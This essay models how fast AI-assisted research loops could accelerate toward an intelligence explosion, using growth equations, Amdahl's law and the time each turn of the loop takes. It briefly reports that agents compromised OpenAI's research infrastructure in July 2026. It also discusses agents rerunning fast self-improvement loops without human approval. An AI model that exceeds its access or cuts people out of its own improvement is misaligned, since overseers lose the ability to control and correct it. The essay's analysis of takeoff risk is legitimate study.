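# Limits on how fast people and machines together can improve their own intelligence

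## The loop in which people and machines improve each other

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own AI systems to help people build better ones, which then help build the next. This repeated process is the human-machine loop. It is one form of what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the development of more capable AI, whether people do most of the work or none of it.

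Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement could set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave people unable to control the resulting systems. As long as people take part in the loop, though, some of the reading, deciding, explaining and checking happens at human speed. This limits how fast the loop can run, as do the computers and experiments that both people and machines have to wait for.

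### One turn of the loop

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a list of the work that goes into a new AI system. Its model is O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did the same for a single job, research at a leading AI company, and sorted more than sixty tasks into six phases. Suppose a team at such a company wants a model that makes fewer mistakes on long programming jobs. One turn of the loop might go like this:

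1. **Decide.** A research lead picks this problem over a dozen others and assigns people and computing time to it.
2. **Design.** A researcher proposes a new way of rewarding the model during training, and specifies an experiment that would show whether it helps.
3. **Build.** The team writes the training code and assembles practice tasks.
4. **Run.** The team trains one small model with the change and a twin without it, and restarts whatever crashes.
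5. **Analyze.** Someone compares the two models and finds out whether the higher score reflects better programming or a loophole in the test.
6. **Communicate.** The researcher writes up the result for the leads, who have to choose whether the change goes into the company's next large training run.

If an improvement is added to the new model and works at full scale, that model replaces the old one as the team's assistant, and the loop starts again. The time between one improved system and the next is the generation time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

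Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, now do much of the building and a growing part of the running. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026, and by August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents do little planning, because a choice between two projects takes a sentence while a training program takes thousands of lines. OpenAI provides stronger evidence by stating directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

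In late 2026, people lead all of the deciding phase and the parts of designing and analyzing that require a judgment. In the communication phase, an agent can draft the report, but whoever makes the decision still has to understand it. People also still intervene in the phases where agents do most of the work. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

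Human decisions can also change the pace of the work that depends on them. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on. Reinforcement learning, one kind of training, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows under tighter restrictions.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. At 2, a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, the AI does large chunks while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, the AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. The person more or less drops out only at 5. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and some tasks may disappear before AI can do them. For example, people write memos of key takeaways because their colleagues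 need them, but AI systems might pass results to each other in some other way.

### From symbiosis to ultraintelligence

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, described such a partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), before the technology for it existed. He divided the labour much as OpenAI does today. He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

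Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking, found none, and in 1957 kept track of his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Putting the data into comparable form took several hours, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. Licklider knew that a sample of one was inadequate, and the percentage deserves little trust. The general pattern is more reliable. A machine can take over the hours of preparation, but it doesn't speed up the person's judgment.

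Licklider also saw that the partners were badly matched in speed. People, he wrote, are "noisy, narrow-band devices", while the computers of his day were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. He proposed that many people share one computer. Researchers at OpenAI now often do the reverse, with one person running several agents at once. Licklider conceded the distant future to "machines alone" but expected a fairly long interim of partnership first. He guessed that the partnership would be useful for 15 years, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

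In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person, their language, physical tools and methods of work, and the training to use them as a single system to be improved. The person takes in information through limited senses, acts through limited movements, and learns only in small steps. Everything else can be redesigned, and a change in one part can make changes to others worthwhile. For instance, an easier way to rearrange text would let a writer keep more complicated notes, which would make new methods of planning practical.

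The report also contains an early design for the loop. Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because the researchers who built the tools were programmers too. He proposed that a group of four to six people try to get better at their own work, using each result as a tool to produce the next. He called this feature of the plan "regenerative." In his scheme, people still had to learn to use each improvement before they could benefit from it.

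In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a version of the loop without people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The argument shows at most that each machine *could* produce a superior successor. The speed of improvement depends on how much better each successor is and how long it takes to design, and the argument doesn't determine either. When the AI theorist Yudkowsky took up Good's paragraph decades later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he therefore recast the question as one of growth rates, asking how much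 a mind gains by reinvesting its thinking in becoming better at thinking.

In *The coming technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he listed several ways it might arrive. Machines might become intelligent in their own right, interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent, or the human intellect might be improved biologically. He called the path through people intelligence amplification, to distinguish it from artificial intelligence. He based his forecast largely on the steady progress of computer hardware, which he expected to drive every route except the biological one.

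### What "combined intelligence" could measure

If people and machines improve together, it matters what is improving. It could be the machine's capability (what the AI system can do by itself), joint output (what people and machines get done together), or human understanding (what people know and can explain). Engelbart's definition of augmenting the intellect combined the last two, covering both gaining comprehension and deriving solutions. This was natural at a time when a person had to comprehend a problem to solve it with a computer's help.

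A machine's capability, the joint output of people and machines, and how much the people learn don't always rise together. For example, a team might run ten experiments a week, approve them at a Monday meeting and read all ten reports. If it gets a new model that programs far better than the old one, the machine's capability has risen, but joint output stays about the same because the team still approves only ten experiments. If the team then lets agents launch small experiments without approval, and the number rises to thirty, joint output rises too if the extra twenty are any good. But the members still have time to read only ten reports, so they learn no more per week than before, and the share of their laboratory's results that anyone on the team knows falls from all of them to a third.

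Something like the second step may already be happening. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Getting help without waiting for an expert increases researchers' output, but OpenAI published no measure of whether they still learn why their experiments broke.

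Joint output can also rise while the machine stays the same, because people get better at using it. Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, noted that a bulldozer lets a person dig much more than a shovel does, but also takes far more training.

The speed of the loop depends most directly on what people and machines produce together, because that output creates the next system. Human understanding affects speed where people steer or check the work. It may also matter a great deal for other reasons, including control, even where the loop would run faster without it.

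### Improvement, acceleration and explosion

AI systems can get better every year without progress speeding up. If AI capability rises by 10 points a year on an imaginary scale, progress is steady. If new tools raise the rate to 20 points a year and it stays there, progress has accelerated only once. An intelligence explosion requires the gains to keep raising the rate, from 20 points a year to 40, then 80, with each increase helping to cause the next. Whether that happens depends on how much harder further gains become, and working it out takes growth equations.

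Engelbart divided an organisation's work into three activities. A is its ordinary work, B is improving how people do that work, and C is improving how they improve it. He held that the returns on extra B investment eventually fall, and that C, aimed at "accelerating the rate of improvement", multiplies the value of both A and B. At an AI company, A would be serving customers with a model, B would be research on a better model, and C would be building agents that speed up that research. The loop is unusual because a single product can serve all three activities, as when the model that customers pay for also writes the code for its successor.

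A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, puts the same distinction into symbols. They write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is the thing being improved at round $k$, such as a model; $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback on how well it does; and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. $X$ can get better round after round while $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same. Liu and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" only when the improver also gets better, which is a stricter definition than the one above.

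In the human-machine loop, the improver is a whole organisation made up of researchers, agents, computers, and the meetings that connect them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, and for the near term the organisation is probably the best answer. Because it has many parts, it can improve unevenly. A new model may write code in a tenth of the time while the person who picks the next experiment takes as long as ever.

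Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, depending on the definition, because AI is likely to give researchers substantial help before it can replace them.

### A first way to say what a limit is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple ratio for the speed of the process in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ changes over time. $O$ is optimization power. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains it as the effort going into making the system smarter. $R$ is recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make the system smarter. If effort triples, progress is three times as fast when recalcitrance stays the same, but no faster when recalcitrance also triples.

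In this picture, a limit is anything that keeps optimization power from growing or makes recalcitrance grow along with it. Slow human review limits optimization power, because the proposals a thousand agents generate overnight add nothing to the effort that reaches the system until someone reads them. Running out of easy discoveries raises recalcitrance. Some limits could count as either. A shortage of computers could mean less optimization power, because the team runs fewer experiments, or more recalcitrance, because each gain is harder to achieve. Bostrom gave no measurable definition of intelligence, so the ratio cannot produce a forecast. It is mostly useful for asking whether a given argument is about optimization power or recalcitrance.

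Bostrom's chapter classifies the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence by duration: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A loop that needs many turns, and waits overnight for a person's decision on each, is too slow for a fast takeoff. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found the chapter's case for speed weak for a different reason. The main grounds for expecting low recalcitrance were stocks of hardware and written material that a new system could exploit at once, but to this participant those stocks seemed largely used up already, and they could give only a one-time boost. The case for fast growth then has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power, the part of the ratio that includes people's time.

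The engineer Eric Drexler argues that real AI development differs from Bostrom's ratio, which has one system, one effort and one resistance. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he describes "multi-channel, human-mediated feedback" rather than a single machine that rewrites itself. Many specialised tools each speed up some part of research, people combine them, and the research then improves the tools. One of his examples is automatic differentiation, software that calculates how changing each of a neural network's internal settings would affect its errors. Researchers used to derive the formulas for this by hand for every new family of models. Another example is the search for good training settings, where better methods often cut the computation needed by a factor of ten or more compared with trying every combination on a grid.

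Any of these channels can become a bottleneck, the step or input that sets the pace of the whole process at a given moment. Drexler lists coding, data preparation, experiment tracking and the management of computing power as bottlenecks that different areas of research share. He argues that relaxing a single one brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them would mean a revolution. The history he gives supports the first claim, since automatic differentiation helped set off the deep-learning boom only in combination with massive datasets and graphics processors. On the second, he thinks comprehensive automation of research tasks will come and only its timing is uncertain. For now, people are among the channels in his account, coordinating the tools and choosing what to do with them, though he thinks a machine could take over the coordination too.

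## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it slows

Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast recalcitrance rises as a system gets better, which Bostrom's ratio doesn't specify. Economists who study research model this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Many recent models of AI improving AI start from the same equation.

### Jones's law

Jones's law relates the speed of progress to the amount of research labour and to how far the technology has already come:

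$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In models of AI research, $A$ usually stands for software efficiency. If $A$ doubles, the same computers do twice as much work. $L$ is research labour, $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale, and $dA/dt$ is how fast $A$ rises.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures duplication loss, the output lost because researchers working at the same time repeat or obstruct one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress when $\lambda = 1$, meaning no loss, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 when $\lambda = 0.6$.

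The exponent $\beta$ measures diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to need more research than the last. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed staff and $\beta = 0.4$, each doubling of $A$ lowers the growth rate by about 24 per cent. If $\lambda = 0.6$, a laboratory would need about 59 per cent more researchers for each doubling to keep its growth rate steady. The values 0.6 and 0.4 are illustrative.

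The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. The paper found that the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has come to require substantially more research labour, as summarised in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

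AI research has used up some easy gains too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A laboratory can make each of these discoveries only once. Progress has stayed fast, but staff numbers at the leading laboratories have more than doubled every year since late 2022, according to the estimates Tadepalli uses. Jones's law predicts this combination of steady growth and a rapidly expanding workforce.

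### When machines do all the research

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do. Research labour is then the number of AI workers that a company's computers can run, so $L = C \cdot A$, where $C$ is the computing power set aside for them. Putting this into Jones's law gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

More efficient software now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It enlarges the workforce, which raises the rate in proportion to $A^{\lambda}$, and it uses up easy discoveries, which lowers the rate in proportion to $A^{-\beta}$. If $\lambda > \beta$, the first effect is stronger and growth is faster than exponential. If $\lambda = \beta$, growth is exponential, and if $\lambda < \beta$, the growth rate falls.

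With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. On a graph, the curve rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, at the end of that period. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. $A$ still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

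*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as growth that keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. This happens when a 1 per cent rise in $A$ raises $dA/dt$ by more than 1 per cent, meaning that the elasticity of $dA/dt$ with respect to $A$ is above 1. In the fully automated case, this elasticity is $1+\lambda-\beta$, so the condition is $\lambda > \beta$. Good's argument for an explosion does not include this condition.

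Nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately in AI research, but past growth reveals their ratio. If growth has been steady, the extra labour must have just offset the diminishing returns, and so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research labour}}$$

This ratio is the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI systems has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. That makes the return 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also collects estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models.

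Chan and colleagues calculate that a return between 1.2 and 1.9 would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if that return lasted after full automation and nothing else got in the way. At 0.83, progress would slow down even if machines did all the work. The estimates come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew alongside the staff, so they may attribute to labour some of the progress that came from added computing power.

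### While people still do much of the work

In the human-machine loop, labour comes from both sides. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add the two together, which in the notation used here is

$$L = H + C \cdot A$$

where $H$ is human labour. When $A$ doubles, only the machine part of the workforce doubles with it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and its AI systems do as much work as another 5. A doubling of efficiency raises total labour from 105 to 110. With $\lambda = 0.6$, those extra hands speed up research by about 3 per cent, while diminishing returns slow the growth rate by 24 per cent. The feedback is real but far too weak to matter.

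The same doubling has very different effects as machine labour grows:

| Machine labour before the doubling (people = 100) | Total labour before and after | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 to 110 | falls 22% |
| 100 | 200 to 300 | falls 3% |
| 200 | 300 to 500 | rises 3% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 to 2,100 | rises 12% |

In general, the elasticity is $1 - \beta + \lambda m$, where $m$ is the machines' share of all research labour. For the values used here, it passes 1 when machines supply two thirds of the labour. If this laboratory hired nobody and bought no computers, its growth rate would fall by more than half before it began to rise. Progress can therefore slow for a time and accelerate later, although real companies keep hiring people and buying computers, which hides any such dip.

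Adding human and machine labour together treats an hour of machine work as a replacement for any hour of human work. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and machines can do only some of them. Both the number of tasks machines can do and their efficiency at those tasks have to increase fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the rest. The same computers have to spread their time over more tasks if machines become able to do more without becoming more efficient.

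Efficiency and the range of tasks each have their own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks. In simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible values, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of runs, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. The 3.45 also depends on a bold assumption, that the length of a task determines whether a machine can do it. Deciding to abandon a project, for example, may take ten minutes and still be among the last things that machines take over.

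### Whether the loop has crossed the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated what the current loop, which includes people, would need to sustain an acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Judging by past models, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put the return to research at about 1, since efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. At that return, the loop sustains an acceleration only if each 4.5-point gain in capability at least doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15 per cent per point.

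One comparison of two models from the AI company Anthropic gives an estimate of how much uplift each point has brought. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear uplift for engineers. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers put their uplift at about four times. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is well short of 15 per cent.

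Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. An engineer's uplift also overstates the gain in research effort, which includes experiments. Correcting for both would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over all sixteen points, and the gain from each point seems to be rising. If the first ten points had raised uplift only to 1.4 times and the last six had raised it from there to 4 times, the recent gain per point would already be above the threshold.

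Later figures also suggest a rising value. According to Anthropic data that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. The loop was probably below the threshold in the spring of 2026, but the estimate is weak evidence of where it stood by the end of the year. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out extended and rapid acceleration.

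A loop can also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until that part can't get much faster. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter how good the agents tuning it are.

### The time it takes to go around the loop

In all these equations, feedback is continuous, so each small gain immediately contributes to further improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that real loops proceed in separate rounds. A team has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one.

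Ord compares this feedback loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. In AI development a step can last months, so a smooth curve can be misleading.

Let $A_n$ be the capability of the system after $n$ turns. Each turn adds some amount that depends on how good the system already is:

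$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

However fast $f$ grows, $A$ can't become infinite after a finite number of turns, because each turn adds only a finite amount. A vertical asymptote needs infinitely many turns before some fixed date. Whether they fit depends on $T_n$, the generation time of turn number $n$. Ord's theorem is that $A$ reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \left(A_{n+1}-A_n\right) = +\infty$$

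The turns must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and their gains must add up without limit. Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many turns are complete by any given date, so $A$ is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, $A$ stays below a fixed ceiling even after infinitely many turns. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, $A$ passes any given level after finitely many turns, and those turns end before a fixed date, which is the start date plus the sum of all the generation times.

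A feedback loop whose turns keep getting shorter has an asymptote only if the lengths of all its turns add up to a finite total. Turns of 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. If each turn takes half as long as the one before, the sum is finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all of them together take four years.

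Whether there is an asymptote depends surprisingly little on the size of the gains. If turn number $n$ takes $1/n$ years, there is no asymptote even if each turn multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. If it takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, there is one even if the gains shrink as $1/n$.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite, but the asymptote is useful because it separates two kinds of process. In one, the loop can turn faster and faster, without limit, until something outside the model constrains it. In the other, each turn takes some minimum time, so once turns are that short, any further acceleration has to come from bigger gains per turn.

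### A human step in every turn

People can supply that floor. Suppose someone has to read the test results and approve the next training run in every turn, and this takes at least $h$ days. Then at most $t/h$ successive turns fit into $t$ days, so the Zeno condition fails and there is no vertical asymptote, however fast the machines become.

This is true even if $h$ is one hour. An hour-long human step would still allow up to 8,760 turns a year, so involving a person doesn't guarantee a manageable pace, which depends on how long the human step takes.

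Suppose the first turn of a loop needs 60 days of machine work and 30 days of human work, one after the other. Each new system halves the machine time for the next turn, while the human time stays the same.

| Turn | Machine days | Human days | Length of turn | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 150 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 195 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 232.5 |
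| 5 | 3.75 | 30 | 33.75 | 266.25 |

The turns shorten toward 30 days but never drop below that, so the pace at most triples. Eight turns fit into the first year and twelve into the second, compared with four a year at the original pace. Without the human step, the turns would last 60, 30, 15 days and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 120 days.

In the example, the human step also becomes the bottleneck. Human work takes a third of the time in the first turn and almost nine tenths in the fifth. At that point, halving the machine time again would save less than two days, while halving the human time would save fifteen. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law.

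### Fast growth with a floor

Even if a feedback loop can run at most three times as fast, yearly progress can more than triple, because each gain builds on the ones before. If each turn of the loop improves the system by 20 per cent, four turns a year make it about twice as good, and twelve make it almost nine times as good.

The gains per turn can grow as well. Ord considers a loop in which each turn adds the square of the current level, so that $f(A) = A^2$. If the level starts at 2 on an imaginary scale, it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Those four turns take 120 days if each lasts 30 days. There is no asymptote, but the growth would look almost the same to the people who approve each turn as if there were one. The theorem does not rule out such gains. Whether they are likely again depends on Jones's law, because the percentage gain from a turn of fixed length rises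 from one turn to the next only if the feedback outweighs diminishing returns.

Overlapping turns make improvements arrive more often. If a company starts a new project every 10 days and each takes 30, three are under way at any time and a better system comes out every 10 days. But a project that starts today can't use the results of one that finishes next week, so going from one improvement to another that builds on it still takes 30 days. When Ord models the loop as a continuous flow with a fixed delay, growth can again be faster than exponential, but it can't reach a vertical asymptote.

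Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar limit in a different way. Burtsev's central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much a small gain in AI capability boosts later research with how much harder later research has become. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If the number is 1.5 and gains take six months to feed back into research, extra researchers and computers can speed up the amplification to at most 1.5 times every six months. Going faster requires shortening the six months or raising the reproduction number.

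In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, adding computers or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because both the benefits of feedback and the harder problems arrive sooner. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop is amplifying itself, and a loop that has just started amplifying itself may look ordinary.

The strongest objection to a human limit on loop speed is that some loops contain no human step. According to Ord, feedback loops in AI research range from decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips, to seconds, for an agent that rewrites the software tools around its own model. Agents could repeat a short loop thousands of times between two human decisions. Ord expects such loops to soon stop producing gains if the model inside them stays the same, because they cover only a small part of what makes a system good at research. That is a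 judgment rather than a measurement, and it becomes less convincing as agents take over more of the process. Chan and colleagues note that developers may be able to keep improving one model with further training instead of training each new one from scratch. If agents could do that without approval, the fast loop would include changes to the model itself.

A company can also shorten or remove the human step, for example by approving ten experiments at once or letting agents start any training run below a certain cost. The 30 days in the example depend both on how fast people read and decide and on what the company chooses to have them review.

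### What a few turns can show

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion would probably go through several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each cycle of improvement takes less time and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles can't get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, assuming that each cycle still adds about the same percentage. Finally, growth levels off as the system approaches a ceiling, which might come from its data, hardware or basic design.

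Ord assumes full automation, so the steep exponential runs at machine speed. If people still do a step in every turn of the loop, the same reasoning implies that the new exponential runs at a human pace, though still faster than the first one. In the 90-day example, most of the acceleration happens in the first nine months.

During the accelerating phase, it would be hard to tell how far the acceleration will go. Turns of 90, 60 and 45 days fit the example, in which turns never fall below 30 days. They fit equally well if the nth turn lasts $180/(n+1)$ days, in which case turns shrink towards zero. The fourth turn would last 37.5 days in the example and 36 under the formula, and an ordinary delay could hide that difference.

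Faster-than-exponential growth also doesn't establish that capability is heading for an asymptote, where it would become infinite in a finite time. If capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability never becomes infinite. A modeller who uses only power laws such as Jones's would still conclude from those three months that it is heading for an asymptote. Ord warns that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. An elasticity above 1 over some period is only weak evidence for one.

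Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. According to Ord's analysis, the choice between such scales does not affect whether there is an asymptote, but it can determine whether growth counts as faster than exponential.

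Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times. Reporting machine and human time separately would be more useful than reporting only the total. In the example, the separate figures show within three turns that machine time has fallen from 60 days to 15 while human time has stayed at 30. This suggests a 30-day floor long before the total gets close to it.

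## How the human share of the work caps the speedup

In the 90-day example, the loop can never run more than three times as fast, because people do a third of the work and get no quicker. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the general rule in 1967. He was writing about programs that run on many processors at once, but the rule applies to any job in which only part of the work gets faster.

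### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of a job by a factor of $s$. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes $p/s$ and the rest still takes $1-p$. The speedup $S$ is the old time divided by the new time:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

As $s$ grows, $p/s$ shrinks towards zero, so $S$ gets closer to $1/(1-p)$ but never exceeds it.

A research project might take people 100 hours, including 20 hours of reading and decision-making that only they can do. If agents do the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, a speedup of 3.6. Even if the agents finished instantly, the project would take 20 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 5. If only 5 of the 100 hours required people, the same agents would cut the project to 14.5 hours, a speedup of 6.9, and the maximum speedup would be 20.

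Making one small step much faster may hardly change the total time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a step that takes 20 per cent of the time and becomes 20 times faster. The whole job then runs only 1.235 times as fast, and the limit would be 1.25 even if the step took no time.

Physical work can also limit the speedup. Economists at Anthropic worked out scenarios for scientific research in *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Radar Digital (2026) reported that current AI roughly doubles output in computational fields, and that output could rise up to 16 times if AI took over every non-physical step, while laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. For comparison, Amdahl's law gives a limit of 16 when about 6 per cent of the original time can't be shortened.

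### What the law takes for granted

Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another, but in real projects some overlap. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that the total time then depends on the longest chain of steps that must wait for each other, and on when people are available. If people and agents in the 100-hour project could work side by side the whole time, the 28 hours would shrink to 20. Overlap gets the project to the speedup limit of 5 sooner, but doesn't raise it.

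The law also assumes a fixed split between the part of the work that speeds up and the part that doesn't. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that no longer fit modern computers. The assumption fits research even less well, because each new model can take over tasks the last one couldn't do.

Finally, Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with agents, gives Gustafson's law of 1988 as the counterpoint. Under Gustafson's law, faster machines can do more work in the same time instead of the same work in less time. Suppose the research team still spends 100 hours per project, 20 on human work and 80 waiting for agents that are now ten times as fast. In those 80 hours the agents do what used to take 800, so the project contains 8.2 times as much work as before. But people still spend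 only 20 hours on it, so whether the result is 8.2 times as valuable depends on how well extra machine work can make up for scarce human attention.

### How easily one kind of work replaces another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At $\sigma = 0$, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At very high values, one can replace the other almost completely, as Whitfill and Wu assume when they add human and machine labour together.

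In research, human and machine work can probably substitute for each other only in part. A team with little time to choose its experiments carefully might run a hundred and keep the best, but someone still has to decide what "best" means. If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, is below 1, a limited supply of one limits total output, no matter how much there is of the other.

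The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Production consists of many tasks, some of which machines can do, and the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between tasks is below 1. As the automated tasks become abundant, the tasks that machines can't do increasingly determine total output. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Tadepalli explains that this is why the three economists emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

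Tadepalli applies the model to AI research. Let $L$ be human labour, $X$ the labour that AI supplies, measured in researchers, and $\alpha$ the share of research tasks that AI can do, weighted by the time they take people. As long as people have no reason to work on the automated tasks, research output is

$$R = \left(\frac{\alpha^{1/\sigma}}{X^{\rho}} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}}{L^{\rho}}\right)^{-1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

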